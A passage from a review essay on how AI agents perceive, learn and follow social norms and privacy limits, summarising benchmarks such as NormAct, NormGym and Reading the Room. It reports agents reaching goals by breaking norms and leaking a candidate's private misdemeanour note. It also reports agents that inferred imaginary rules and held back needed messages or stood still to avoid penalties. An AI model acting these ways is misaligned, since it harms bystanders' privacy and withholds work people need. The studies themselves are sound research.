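| GPT-4o | 26.7% | 12.9% | 52.3% |
| Random choice | 30.2% | 30.1% | 30.2% |

GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the human when the right answer was to watch or wait, but was right only about half the time when it had to act. Most of the models' mistakes came from copying other people. On the questions with four options, Gemini 3 Flash chose another person's action 58.9 per cent of the time. Telling models not to copy improved their scores, but they still scored far below the human. This comparison is weak because the human score comes from only one person.

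Training on more first-person material lowered the average score of five open models from 29.9 to 18.2 per cent, but hardly changed their general understanding of first-person scenes. Jung, Lee and colleagues suggest that such material lets models work out what the camera wearer is doing from visible hands and feet, which these photographs don't show. Training on similar questions did help, raising Qwen3.5's score from 29.0 to 75.2 per cent. The model then copied people much less but more often chose actions that were impossible from where it stood.

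In the pilot with EgoNormia questions, which test judgements about norms, Gemini 3 Flash's score fell from 66.9 to 32.4 per cent when the researchers replaced the option "none of the above" with an action that somebody in the video was performing. An action from an unrelated video lowered the score only to 62.6 per cent. The larger drop probably overstates the error, because the questions were not restricted to roles that only one person can fill, so some of the copied actions may have been acceptable.

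In Leibo and colleagues' terms, a model that copies the batter recognizes the situation but is wrong about which person it is in that situation. In Ana's meeting, the manager can tell Ben to redo his figures and nobody minds. If an agent concludes that this is what people in the meeting do, and tells Ben the same thing, it has correctly observed a norm but missed that the norm applies only to the manager.

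### Reaching the goal by breaking the norm

In *NormAct*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow norms while working on something else. They built 550 simulated scenes, 50 for each of eleven everyday tasks. In each scene, the agent can reach its goal with or without breaking a norm. For example, it might be told to get to a bin across the road, but not told about the pedestrian crossing in view.

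The model receives a picture from the agent's viewpoint, a second picture that labels the objects with numbers, the goal, and a list of possible actions such as speaking to someone, taking an object or waiting. It returns a sequence of actions, which the simulator carries out. The model then sees the result and can continue for up to three rounds. A separate program scores whether the agent reached the goal and whether it followed the norm. It scores only actions, so a model that writes about respecting privacy and then walks into a bedroom fails. The researchers confirmed that each scene has a solution that meets both criteria.

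GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro each attempted every scene in three conditions, for 1,650 trials per condition. With no guidance, the model received only the goal. With a category hint, it also received a broad reminder such as "Please follow traffic rules." In the third condition, it received the specific rule, such as to use the crosswalk. Joint success is the share of trials in which the model both reached the goal and followed the norm.

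| Guidance | Followed the norm | Joint success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7% | 20.3% |
| Category hint | 43.9% | 34.5% |
| Stated rule | 63.8% | 50.6% |

Without guidance, the agents reached the goal in 67.4 per cent of trials. In 779 of the 1,650 trials, or nearly half, they reached it by breaking the norm. The category hint raised compliance by 19 percentage points without telling the agents what to do, so they must have already known many of the norms but failed to use them.

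The averages hide large differences between tasks:

| Task | Followed the norm: no guidance | Followed the norm: stated rule | Joint success: no guidance | Joint success: stated rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take a toy when somebody is in the way | 38.0% | 97.0% | 38.0% | 97.0% |
| Find a drink in a friend's home | 56.0% | 100.0% | 34.0% | 59.3% |
| Ask for directions without interrupting | 68.7% | 92.7% | 56.0% | 42.7% |
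| Help find a ball that is in a private bedroom | 0.7% | 71.3% | 0.7% | 47.3% |
| Mop the floor and put the mop back | 0.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% | 50.0% |
| Eat, then wash the dish | 0.0% | 42.7% | 0.0% | 36.7% |
| Collect a parcel or toy where others are queueing | 9.3% | 32.0% | 9.3% | 32.0% |
| Cross a road at the crossing | 37.3% | 38.7% | 27.3% | 29.3% |

The agents may have scored zero on the mop and dish tasks more because they stopped too early than because they lacked manners. In both tasks, the norm requires another action after the goal has been reached, but a trial ends once the model decides that its task is complete. In the road-crossing task, stating the rule hardly helped, so the agents probably had trouble turning the rule into a route.

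Some of the norms are also stricter than many people's. In the bedroom task, a friend asks the agent to help find his ball, which is visible through an open door. The agent may tell him where the ball is or point to it, but it must not enter the room or pick anything up. Plenty of guests would fetch the ball. Zhao and colleagues give no scores for people, so it isn't clear how far below ordinary human behaviour 0.7 per cent is. They acknowledge that their norms are not universal and that their scenes leave out much of real life. Newer models than these three are available. The gains from guidance are more informative than the absolute scores, because the scenes and the scoring stayed the same when guidance was added.

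### Which information helped

To find out what the agents were missing, Zhao and colleagues gave one model, Gemini 3 Pro, three further kinds of help:

- Retrieved norms. A search program looked through NormBank, a collection of more than 150,000 norms for particular settings, and added the five that best matched the task, the visible objects and the location.
- Scene facts. A person described the relevant part of the scene without stating the norm, for example that a marked crossing is visible between the agent and its destination.
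- A generated cue. A small model called NormPredictor looked at the picture and wrote a short description with a norm that might apply.

| Help for Gemini 3 Pro | Reached the goal | Followed the norm | Joint success | Followed the norm but missed the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% | 2.1% |
| Retrieved norms | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% | 1.4% |
| Category hint | 78.9% | 43.5% | 43.5% | 0.0% |
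| Generated cue | 74.2% | 50.2% | 46.0% | 4.2% |
| Scene facts | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% | 16.9% |
| Stated rule | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% | 10.8% |

The retrieved norms raised compliance by only 2.9 points, or 16 scenes out of 550. Giving Gemini facts about the scene worked almost as well as stating the rule. Telling it that there was a crossing would have helped little if it hadn't already learned that people use crossings. The comparison suggests that its main problem was identifying which details of the scene mattered.

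This conclusion needs some care, because whoever wrote the scene facts had already picked out, from the dozens of things in each picture, the one or two that bear on the norm. Mentioning a detail also implies that it is important. If a friend mentions a crossing while you are walking to the bin, you will probably take it as advice to use it. The description in the bedroom task even included an instruction to consider whether to enter although the door was open, which comes close to stating the norm.

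The scene facts also can't show whether an agent failed to see something or saw it and ignored it, since a written description would fix either problem. The researchers had another model label the cause of each failure, and without guidance the most common label was failure to infer the norm, which covered 47.3 per cent of all trials. This result and EgoNormia's low share of perception errors both support the view that the agents mostly saw the crossing but attached no importance to it.

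Retrieval did help in EgoNormia, where it raised GPT-4o's score from 39.8 to 49.2 per cent. The results probably differ because the programs retrieved different material. In EgoNormia, GPT-4o received five worked examples from the same benchmark, chosen because their situations resembled the one in the video. Five random examples raised its score only to 41.3 per cent, so the similarity mattered. In NormAct, the program retrieved general norms, and nobody checked whether they were relevant. A search based on "bread", "table" and "kitchen" could easily return norms about eating politely and miss the one about washing up. An agent needs some idea of which feature of the scene matters before it can search for the right norm.

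A longer list of office norms would therefore probably do little to help Ana's assistant. A note beside the calendar entry, such as "medical; team not told", would be more useful, but a person or program would have to write it.

### Why trade-offs grew with guidance

As guidance became more explicit, fewer trials failed overall, but more of them failed because the agent pursued either the goal or the norm at the expense of the other.

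| Share of all trials | No guidance | Category hint | Stated rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any failure | 79.7% | 65.5% | 49.4% |
| Failed to infer the norm | 47.3% | 32.8% | 12.5% |
| Traded goal against norm | 6.8% | 18.0% | 21.9% |

This is partly because an agent can't weigh a norm against its goal until it has noticed the norm. With guidance, more agents notice the norm, and some of them then fail to act on it.

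The wording of the rules probably contributes too. Many of them prohibit an action without giving the agent another way to reach its goal. In the directions task, two people are talking and a third is free. When the prompt included a rule against interrupting conversations, compliance rose from 68.7 to 92.7 per cent, but joint success fell from 56.0 to 42.7 per cent. In half the trials with this rule, the agent followed the norm but did not get directions, presumably because it spoke to nobody.

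The labels may exaggerate the shift. GPT-4o-mini assigned them after seeing the original prompt. When that prompt states the rule, GPT-4o-mini can't easily conclude that the agent failed to infer it, so the same behaviour is likely to get a different label. A person who checked 120 of the labels agreed with 97, but had seen GPT-4o-mini's choices first. The figures for joint success don't depend on the labels and show the same problem.

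A designer could reduce these failures by pairing each restriction with an acceptable alternative. For example, an assistant told only "Don't discuss Ana's health" may say nothing when Ben needs to know who will present her slides. The designer could add "Say when she'll be back, and offer to find cover."

### NormPredictor

NormPredictor, a small vision-language model with about two billion weights, is meant to identify norms that an agent would otherwise miss. To train it, Zhao and colleagues generated 100 pictures for each of the eleven tasks. GPT-5.4 received each picture with the relevant norm and wrote two sentences connecting them, and people screened the results. After training, NormPredictor could write a similar text for a new picture and goal without being given the norm. Gemini 3 Pro then received this text before planning its actions.

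The cue raised Gemini's compliance from 21.6 to 50.2 per cent and its joint success from 19.5 to 46.0 per cent. When the researchers withheld the picture from NormPredictor but not from Gemini, joint success fell to 15.8 per cent, lower than with no cue. Compliance was still 36.7 per cent, probably because some goals hint at the norm, as when having to cross a road suggests that there may be a rule about where to cross. But cues written without the picture often stopped Gemini from reaching its goal.

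A person judged that 67.3 per cent of the cues identified the right norm. Accuracy ranged from 34 per cent for queues to 100 per cent for offering an elderly person a seat. Agents did not always act correctly when the cue was right. In the bedroom task, 94 per cent of the cues were right, but Gemini achieved joint success in only 16 per cent of the scenes.

These results show that a small model can learn to point out socially relevant details, but NormPredictor was tested on new pictures of the same eleven kinds of task it had trained on, so the test included no new norms. A human-written hint such as "follow traffic rules" led to joint success in 43.5 per cent of scenes, almost as often as NormPredictor's hints did. NormPredictor's advantage is that nobody has to decide in advance which hint fits. To keep that advantage in an office or a hospital, it would have to recognise norms for which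 it had no training pictures.

### A robot with written norms

Another approach is to have designers write down both the norms and the signs that they apply. Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad (2024) tried this in *SONAR* with Nao, a small humanoid robot. In December 2022, at Delft University of Technology, 25 adults each talked to two versions of it in random order. One version was a chatbot that replied to what people said. The other used the same language model but also followed written norms. It greeted people when they came within a sociable distance, kept its voice low when a conversation became personal, and looked where they looked.

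Some of the rules used fuzzy logic, which lets a description apply to a degree. A distance of two metres might count as medium to degree 0.7 and as low to degree 0.5, so the robot can shift gradually from a social manner to a personal one.

Participants had to greet the robot, put on a captain's hat and play the part, tell it a secret, show interest in an object, and say goodbye. The robot was supposed to recognise each situation and adapt, for example by saluting the captain, speaking formally and saying "Sir". It succeeded in 77 per cent of cases on average. Its accuracy, which also counts reactions at the wrong time as errors, was 63 per cent.

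The designers had already given the robot the norms and the reactions, so most of its mistakes were in perceiving the situation. It treated its partner as a captain whenever it saw the hat, even when the hat was lying on the table, so it responded correctly to all 25 captains but also reacted 11 times when it shouldn't have. When it tried to judge which object interested the participant, it had 26 false alarms and 13 correct responses. The designers had also expected people to lean in when they told a secret, but nobody moved significantly closer, so the robot had to rely on words such as "secret".

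The participants nevertheless preferred the norm-aware version. They rated it as more sociable, considerate and proactive than the chatbot, among other qualities, and the researchers report that people trusted it more and enjoyed the conversations more. It took about a third of a second longer to reply on average, and nobody mentioned the difference.

It is harder to say how much of this came from the norms, because the norm-aware robot also started conversations, asked questions and moved more expressively. People might prefer a lively robot to a passive one whatever norms it follows. The researchers wrote the rules with the five tasks in mind, and about two-thirds of the participants were doctoral students or researchers. The chatbot was also a weak comparison, since its language model was far less capable than current ones. The experiment is better evidence that people tolerate clumsy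 attempts at good manners than that written norms are the best way to produce them.

### When the letter and the spirit part

The captain's hat caused trouble because a simple sign stood in for a social fact, and rules put into words have a similar weakness. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) distinguishes the letter of a law, which is its literal meaning, from its spirit, which is its perceived intention and takes human judgement to identify. The same distinction applies to norms.

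*Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes an experiment about a flat where shoes are prohibited in order to keep the floor clean. The letter and the spirit of this rule can agree or conflict:

| A visitor arrives | Letter | Spirit |
|---|---|---|
| in dirty boots | Broken | Broken |
| barefoot, with clean feet | Kept | Kept |
| in brand-new shoes | Broken | Kept |
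| barefoot, with very dirty feet | Kept | Broken |

People consider both the letter and the spirit of a rule when they judge whether someone has broken it. Earlier work described in the same paper found that language models' judgements in such cases correlate very highly with people's. But the researchers had told these models the rule, its purpose and the relevant facts before asking them to judge a visitor, whereas an agent in the visitor's place has to work these out itself.

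Arnold and Scheutz (2023), in *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, argue that agents cannot learn the spirit of a norm from data alone, for instance by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards), and also need common-sense inference. For example, suppose a delivery robot has watched fifty guests arrive at a flat in dirty shoes and take them off. The guests could be following a rule about shoes, dirt, or noise for the neighbours downstairs. The robot has wheels, so a rule only about shoes would let it drive straight in from a wet street. If the rule is about dirt, the robot should wipe its wheels first, but wiping them won't help if the rule is about noise.

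The robot could learn more from how the host treats an unusual guest. If she asks someone in brand-new shoes to take them off, dirt is probably not her only concern. She may also keep the rule because her family always has, just as everyone at the firm wears a jacket to present to clients. A custom like that has no further purpose that could justify exceptions, so following it exactly matters more.

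When a norm's purpose is unclear, an agent can often satisfy both its letter and its spirit with little effort. For example, a guest in new shoes can still take them off at the door. *Learning from Learning Machines* also reports that breaches of the letter are harder to overcome than breaches of the spirit, perhaps because the former look intentional.

Sometimes no such option exists. Suppose the host is out and can't be reached, the robot's wheels are muddy, and the fridge is on the far side of a pale carpet. Crossing the carpet would follow the letter of the rule but violate its spirit. If the bag contains ice cream, the robot should leave it at the door, even though it will melt. If the bag contains insulin that will spoil in the heat, the host would almost certainly rather clean the carpet, so the robot should put the insulin in the fridge and leave her a message about the mud.

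## Learning unfamiliar norms from other people's reactions

An agent may know from its training text that guests often take off their shoes, but it can't know about a custom that one office invented. Suppose the assistant from Ana's team starts helping the Lisbon office, and its first few messages get no reply. It might eventually notice that everyone there begins messages with a project number, and that colleagues also ignored someone who left it out.

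Working out an unfamiliar norm requires normative competence, the ability to learn from sanctions. The hard part is often telling which behaviour a sanction was for. The silence in Lisbon could be a reaction to the missing number or the length of the messages, or it could be due to a public holiday.

Familiar norms are a poor test of this ability. If an agent joins the back of a queue, it may have learned to do so from the people in front of it or remembered it from training, and its behaviour looks the same either way. NormAct uses familiar norms, such as those for crossings and queues, so it can't separate the two explanations. To separate them, researchers use invented silly rules. A model may still know that a rule might concern doors or seats, but it can't know in advance which door or seat.

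### NormGym

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) puts a newcomer in a simulated café on a grid, with five to nine other agents. The newcomer has two goals, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. At each step it can move one square or wait. The others are simple programs that know the café's hidden norm, except for one that ignores it. Whenever an agent breaks the norm, a red cross appears on it for one step. Nothing prevents a violation, but each one deducts 20 points and reaching a goal adds only 10, so a single violation cancels the reward for both goals.

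There are 50 norms in four families:

- Access norms (12) restrict where agents may go. For example, nobody may leave by the left door.
- Procedure norms (11) restrict how or when an agent acts. For example, nobody may move on two turns in a row.
- Coordination norms (16) set the shape of the queue at the counter, which may have to bend, zigzag or follow a wall.
- Allocation norms (11) govern shared resources. For example, agents in orange shirts must sit at the top left and agents in green at the bottom left.

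The newcomer has 200 steps to learn. At each step, the model that controls it receives a picture and a written description of the scene, chooses a move, and writes down its best guess at the norm and its confidence in that guess. Li and colleagues call this guess the model's belief. If the newcomer finishes its errand early, it comes back as a new customer but keeps its memory.

After that, the belief no longer changes, and the model receives it as text in six new episodes, three in the café and three in another place, such as a library or a bank. In each episode the shortest route breaks the norm, so the newcomer can't comply by luck. As in NormAct, joint success requires the newcomer to reach its goals without any violation.

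| Joint success in the café | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4% | 48.5% | 66.7% | 30.3% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4% | 45.5% | 20.8% | 48.5% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1% | 0.0% | 37.5% | 15.2% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100.0% | 84.8% | 91.7% | 84.8% | 90.7% |
| Best human attempt per norm, 25 norms | 100% | 100% | 88% | 67% | 88% |

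Four smaller open models reached at most 3.3 per cent. What the models learned mostly carried over to other places, where Opus 5 still reached 51.3 per cent.

The fourth row shows that GPT-5.6 Sol can usually follow a norm it has been told. It mainly struggles to work out the norm itself, especially for queues, where its score rises from 20.8 to 91.7 per cent when someone tells it the right shape. Getting around the café isn't the problem either, since Opus 5 scored 95.7 per cent for reaching its goals when violations didn't count.

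The last row shows only the best human attempt at each norm, because Li and colleagues wanted to confirm that people can learn the norms, not to measure the average person. Fifty people each tried two of the 25 norms, so each norm had about four attempts. If every attempt had a 41 per cent chance of success, at least one of four would succeed for about 88 per cent of norms (1 − 0.59⁴). The table therefore doesn't rule out that an ordinary person would do worse than Opus 5.

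Li and colleagues also used trial and error to train programs without a language model, for a million steps per norm. The better of two designs reached only 12.7 per cent. These programs had learned to reach nearly all their goals in the café when there were no penalties, but with penalties they spent more than half their steps waiting, and in about a fifth of the test episodes they only waited. Because an agent that stands still seldom offends anyone, a test of norm learning must also count the goals it reaches.

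### 173 moves that changed nothing

The stronger models learned quickly at first. Their beliefs improved over the first 50 steps and then levelled off short of the truth, although the models went on breaking the norm and receiving penalties. (GPT-5.6 Sol graded the beliefs. Human raters who saw its grades agreed with about 70 per cent of them.)

The model's beliefs improved most after its own violations, less after it saw someone else receive a cross, and hardly at all after it saw others behave acceptably. Most people who did the same task reported relying on watching others, or on both watching others and their own mistakes.

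In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents must not move within six squares of someone from another group. It kept this rule from step 40 to step 96, although other agents made 173 such moves in that time and none received a cross. It dropped the rule only when it received a penalty itself.

Let q be the chance that a violation draws a sanction. If the belief were true, and each sanction were independent of the others, the chance of seeing n violations go unpunished would be

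(1 − q)ⁿ

In NormGym every violation is punished (q = 1), so a single unpunished move refutes the belief. The model is told that a red cross means a violation, but not explicitly that every violation gets one, so it could reasonably allow for some leniency. Even if only one violation in twenty were punished in the café, the chance of 173 violations all going unpunished would be 0.95¹⁷³, or about 0.00014. A model that started out 90 per cent sure of its belief, and gave the other 10 per cent to such moves being allowed, should have ended up about 0.13 per cent sure.

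The independence assumption matters outside the simulation. If everyone at Ana's firm lets the managing partner interrupt, an agent can learn little from her 173 unpunished interruptions about what would happen if Cleo interrupted. The agent has to consider who goes unpunished, as well as how often interruptions go unpunished.

Some of the difference between first-hand and second-hand learning may come from how the experiment presents evidence. When the newcomer breaks the norm, the model receives a note in the text, and the software keeps a record of up to five older violations after they drop out of the model's ten-step memory. When another agent breaks it, the only sign is a cross in the picture, which disappears a step later. Models may therefore miss other agents' sanctions rather than ignore them. This is a weaker explanation for the 173 moves, since no crosses appeared. Researchers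 could settle the question by writing every agent's sanctions into the text.

Designers can easily build the same bias into a real assistant. If its memory stores complaints people address to it, but not the awkward pause after Ben's joke, it will have to make each mistake itself to learn from it.

### When the sanction is silence

*Reading the Room* uses a sanction closer to the one in Lisbon. A newcomer and two insiders, all language models, answer 50 difficult exam questions. They answer each question alone, then revise over several rounds after reading one another's reasoning. The insiders share their reasoning with the newcomer only if its last message followed their norm. Otherwise, the newcomer gets "No response." The insiders' reasoning makes the newcomer's answers more accurate, so it benefits from learning the norm. It mostly observes at first and takes part more often as the experiment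 goes on.

The 48 norms are about how to write messages. A message might have to include a smiley, have exactly three paragraphs, begin with the invented word "gramblix", or use "drendal" instead of "and". The newcomer's instructions don't mention a norm, only that it should find constructive ways to restart the discussion if others won't engage.

In the simplest condition, the newcomer had only a memory of its last ten debates to help it. Its accuracy stayed below 0.3, and it seldom followed the norm, even when the model was Claude Sonnet. The memory contained examples of correct behaviour and of refusals, but nothing prompted the model to look for a rule in them.

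The researchers then added a normative module, a separate component that estimates the group's norm and edits the newcomer's draft before the others see it. The idea had appeared earlier in *Normative Modules* (2024), which describes agents in a world where several authorities announce norms but the group follows only one authority. Agents with a module identified that authority faster than agents without one. When there was a single authority and nobody obeyed it, the agents with a module were also better at ignoring it, much as Cleo should ignore a written dress code that everyone disregards.

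*Reading the Room* compares four designs:

1. Direct Edit receives transcripts of the insiders' conversations and rewrites the newcomer's draft to be consistent with them. It never puts a rule into words.
2. Infer + Edit reads the transcripts, describes the norm in a sentence or two, and rewrites the draft to satisfy that description.
3. Contrastive also uses failures. It checks whether the replies to the newcomer addressed the question or were refusals. Then it compares the insiders' messages with the ones that met with refusal, and looks for the simplest rule that separates them. After later debates it checks this rule against the transcripts, works out what was wrong with it, and revises it. Finally, it edits the draft.
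4. Theory of Mind, named after the ability to reason about what others think, first lists what the insiders do and the newcomer doesn't. It writes down its own best guess and what it is still unsure about. Next it estimates what each insider takes the norm to be, and how strongly that insider is teaching or enforcing it. It combines these into a revised rule and edits the draft.

The modules helped a great deal, but unevenly. Direct Edit did best on average, with messages that followed the norm about 61 per cent of the time. Infer + Edit reached 63 per cent with Gemma 4 31B but only 6 per cent with the smaller Qwen3 8B, probably because a wrong description spoils every edit that relies on it. In a trial with six norms, having the Theory of Mind module also estimate what the insiders thought of the newcomer raised norm-following only from 20.0 to 21.1 per cent.

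Norms that required one extra symbol or phrase were the easiest. The hardest included using the word "true" exactly twice, which the newcomer's messages did about 6 per cent of the time. The modules may still have learned that norm, since models often miscount words even when asked for a specific number. Other failures are harder to explain. With Direct Edit, Qwen3 8B began messages with "gramblix" 62 per cent of the time when that was the norm, but with "zorbax" less than 2 per cent of the time when that was the norm, although a method that can learn the first rule should be able to learn the second.

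The wording of the prompts also affects these results. The instructions for the Contrastive and Theory of Mind modules state that a hidden norm exists and that it may involve required symbols or formatting, a hint the assistant in Lisbon would not get. But Contrastive's editing instructions also require plain text without special characters, while about a third of the norms require a symbol or an emoji. This conflict may explain some of Contrastive's zero scores.

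### Copying more than the group requires

Real groups have habits as well as norms. In another experiment in *Reading the Room*, individual insiders had habits that the group didn't enforce. Copying such habits is called over-imitation.

A careful observer could often tell a norm from a personal habit. Suppose the norm is to include a smiley, and two insiders follow it. One also writes everything in lowercase, and the other uses a lot of exclamation marks. Both get answers, even though the first uses no exclamation marks and the second uses capitals. Neither habit can be necessary, so the smiley is the only candidate left.

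The modules didn't reason this way. The better they followed the norm, the more they also copied the habits, and many copied the habits more often than they followed the norm. Contrastive and Theory of Mind, which are meant to attend to sanctions, over-imitated somewhat less. But in one case where the norm was to include a lightning-bolt symbol, the Theory of Mind module inferred that every message also needed a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". In another case, the norm was to include a star, but Contrastive inferred that it was to include "velmish".

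Some of this copying follows from the modules' instructions. Direct Edit has to make the draft consistent with the patterns in the transcripts, which include the insiders' habits. Copying everything also keeps a newcomer from learning which quirks matter, because nobody refuses to answer once its messages contain all of them. To find out, it would have to leave out one quirk at a time and see whether the insiders still replied, and none of the modules has a step for planning that.

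The researchers next limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words and told both the newcomer and the module about the limit. They also gave the insiders long-winded habits, such as opening with a fourteen-line sonnet, so a newcomer that copied them could run out of room for the answer or the norm. Nearly every combination of module and model became much less accurate and followed the norm much less often. Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model in the earlier tests, lost more than half its performance on both measures with every module.

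*Reading the Room* interprets these drops as a sign that the models kept copying when they had good reason to stop. The inference is plausible but indirect, and not all the laborious habits were as pointless as writing a sonnet. One was reasoning in at least twelve numbered steps, which a sensible newcomer might well adopt for a hard exam question.

### How children compare

Psychologists studied over-imitation in children long before anyone looked for it in language models. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* recounts the experiment that first showed it, in which 3- and 4-year-olds watched someone get a reward out of a transparent puzzle box and then copied even the steps that plainly did nothing. Later studies found the same behavior in adults and across cultures, but not in other apes. *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* describes how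 chimpanzees left out the useless steps and went for the reward when they could see how the box worked.

Much of what people need to learn from one another has no visible purpose, so the chimpanzees may be less clever than they seem. A child who watches adults clink their glasses before drinking can't work out the reason from the glasses, but she would be right to assume that it is simply a custom.

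According to *Reading the Room*, children differ from models by copying selectively. They copy less when another explanation is available or when a useless step disadvantages them. *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation* also describes children as strategic imitators who adjust what they copy depending on whether they are learning a practical skill or a social convention.

Other research suggests that people copy less selectively. *Social Learning in the Real-World* reports high levels of over-imitation among children and adults who didn't know they were in an experiment, and describes this as consistent with nearly indiscriminate copying. *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans* notes that adults reproduce useless steps more faithfully than preschool children do. So excessive copying by models isn't enough to show that they lack something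 people have.

The two kinds of experiment also measure different things. In the box experiments, a step is useless if it doesn't help to open the box, and the child usually has no evidence about whether anyone would mind if she skipped it. In the debates, a habit is useless if the group doesn't enforce it, and the newcomer has transcripts with evidence about that. One theory is that children follow a "copy-all, refine later" strategy. That would be reasonable for an agent in its first week in Lisbon, since an unnecessary sign-off does less harm than a missing project number. The modules in these experiments copied habits but were poor at working out later which ones to drop.

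### Whether distracting habits mislead strong models

Li and colleagues seem to contradict this, because they found that a distracting habit did little harm. They took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect score and gave all the other agents an extra habit that never got a cross, such as pausing after every move or always leaving by the same door. The model kept its perfect score on six of the norms and never named the habit as the norm.

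Two differences help reconcile the results. GPT-5.6 Sol is far more capable than the models in the debates. It was also tested only on eight norms it had already mastered, which excluded any it initially found confusing, so its scores could only stay the same or fall. The two norms on which its scores fell both prohibited leaving by a particular door. In one of these cases, the model inferred rules about queueing and right of way from the pauses and missed the rule about the door.

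NormGym's main score also does not detect most copying. A newcomer that copies everyone else by pausing after every move counts as successful if it reaches its goals within 100 steps. In the debates, the same behaviour would count as over-imitation.

The models' written beliefs in NormGym contain many imaginary rules. Li and colleagues split each final belief into separate rules and had GPT-5.6 Sol classify them. Of Opus 5's rules, 43 per cent had no basis in the true norm, and another 29 per cent repeated general instructions such as avoiding collisions. For one queueing norm, Opus 5 correctly described where the queue bends and how to join it, but added that agents had to leave by a certain route and keep clear of the doorways. Opus 5 nevertheless had the highest score of any model, because an agent can obey a few imaginary rules and still reach the counter.

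The extra rules would matter more in an office. An assistant that wrongly infers that nobody in Lisbon writes before ten will hold back a message that somebody needs at nine. Because nobody objects to a message it never sent, it may keep following this rule for months.

### Whether training helps

Li and colleagues tried to train normative competence into Qwen3-VL-4B, a small vision-language model. They used 33 of the norms for training and kept back 17 from the same families for the test. The model did one of four kinds of exercise:

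- Norm selection: read a history of moves and sanctions and pick the norm from a list.
- Compliant action: choose a good next move that the norm allows.
- Norm judgement: decide whether another agent's proposed move would break the norm, without seeing the reaction.
- Action and judgement: a mixture of the previous two.

Each version then went through the full NormGym procedure with norms it had never met.

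| Training | Score on the exercise, before and after | Joint success in NormGym | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.0% | 23.5% |
| Norm selection | 16.6% → 47.0% | 3.9% | 33.3% |
| Compliant action | 26.0% → 55.7% | 2.0% | 43.1% |
| Norm judgement | 53.4% → 79.9% | 0.0% | 23.5% |
| Action and judgement | 39.7% → 70.2% | 13.7% | 44.1% |

The model learned every exercise fairly well, even for norms outside its training set, but little of this carried over to learning a norm through interaction. The best result, 13.7 per cent, is about seven successes in 51 episodes. Since the test used each norm three times, those successes could have come from as few as three norms.

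Li and colleagues suggest that judging others and choosing one's own actions work better together than separately. They may be right, but every version except norm judgement also trained on successful runs by other models before the exercises. This could explain why norm judgement alone brought no improvement. It doesn't explain why the mixture did better than compliant action, since both had the earlier training.

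Training also didn't fix the main weakness. The models still hardly revised their beliefs when they saw how others behaved or what happened to them. This may be partly because each exercise rewarded a single answer to a snapshot of the café, so the model never had to form a belief, hold on to it for fifty steps and give it up when the evidence changed. Exercises that reward good revisions might work better, and so might a larger model. But the evidence in Lisbon would still be less clear than in NormGym, where sanctions are public and immediate and the norm never changes. In Lisbon, a colleague's silence can take two days to notice and may mean nothing.

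The simplest remedy is a person who will explain the rule, which neither experiment offers the newcomer. GPT-5.6 Sol's joint success more than doubled when somebody told it the norm. If the assistant's messages to Lisbon keep going unanswered, it should probably call someone there and ask why. A colleague can easily tell it about project numbers but may find it harder to explain how long a message can be before people stop reading it.

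## What an agent may record, infer and pass on

An agent has to observe people to adapt to them, and some people would rather not be observed. To keep Ana's hospital appointment from her team, the assistant has to know about the appointment and who is on the call. It will also answer Ben better if it has heard how he and Ana usually talk.

An agent observing someone can record their words, image or data, infer something nobody told it (such as that Ana is ill), and pass information on to someone else. These are separate acts, and consent to one is not consent to the others. Ana's colleagues agreed to an assistant that takes notes, but not to a record of who sounded bored. Dhananjay Yadav, who runs the Indian wearables company NeoSapien, told Shivam (2026), in *AI wearables can listen and watch*, that somebody might accept a transcript of a meeting but object if software analysed her emotions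 or a company trained a model on her words.

### Contextual integrity

Most research on what agents may pass on uses contextual integrity, a theory the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. Under this theory, a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting the information comes from. *Loose Lips* (2026) gives the example of medical data, which a patient expects to reach her physician but not a loan officer at her bank.

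*PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) lists the five parameters the theory uses to describe each flow: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle (the terms on which the information moves, for example in confidence or with the subject's consent). If the assistant reads Ana's calendar entry aloud, the flow is improper. The table changes one parameter at a time.

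| Parameter | In the meeting | Changed to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | The assistant | Ana, in a message to the team | Proper, since it is her news |
| Recipient | Ben and the rest of the team | Her husband, who is collecting her | Proper, unless she has kept it from him |
| Subject | Ana | Her father, whom she is taking to hospital | Still improper, and Ana's permission alone may no longer be enough |
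| Type of information | Why she is away | When she will be back | Proper in most offices |
| Transmission principle | She shared her calendar so that the agent could arrange appointments | She asked the agent to tell anyone who wonders | Proper |

A "confidential" label on the calendar entry can't capture these differences, because it describes only the type of information.

The parameters describe a flow, but to judge it the agent also needs to know what the people in the setting expect. If it infers from three hospital visits that Ana is seriously ill, nobody sent it that information, so it is unclear which terms apply. New devices are difficult for a different reason: people haven't had time to settle what a dinner guest's bracelet may pass on, as they have over centuries for the guest herself.

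### Whether agents respect these limits at work

Early privacy tests were simple. ConfAIde tested models on short written scenarios, and PrivacyLens gave them the whole history of a task and scored one final action. By 2025, Gemini and GPT-5 models could complete ConfAIde without leaking a secret, according to *Measuring Physical-World Privacy Awareness of Large Language Models* (Shen, Li and Li, 2025). Newer tests give agents an ordinary job and let them find the private information as they work.

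*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on 936 office tasks in simulated versions of programs such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. In one task, the agent's user, a recruiting coordinator, asks it to email an engineering manager about where each job candidate stands. She wants the email to be complete and to use the wording of the sources, which include a note that one candidate disclosed a misdemeanour from 2017. The manager needs to know the candidates' interview stages, experience and references. GPT-6 Astra also included the note, which the manager does not need.

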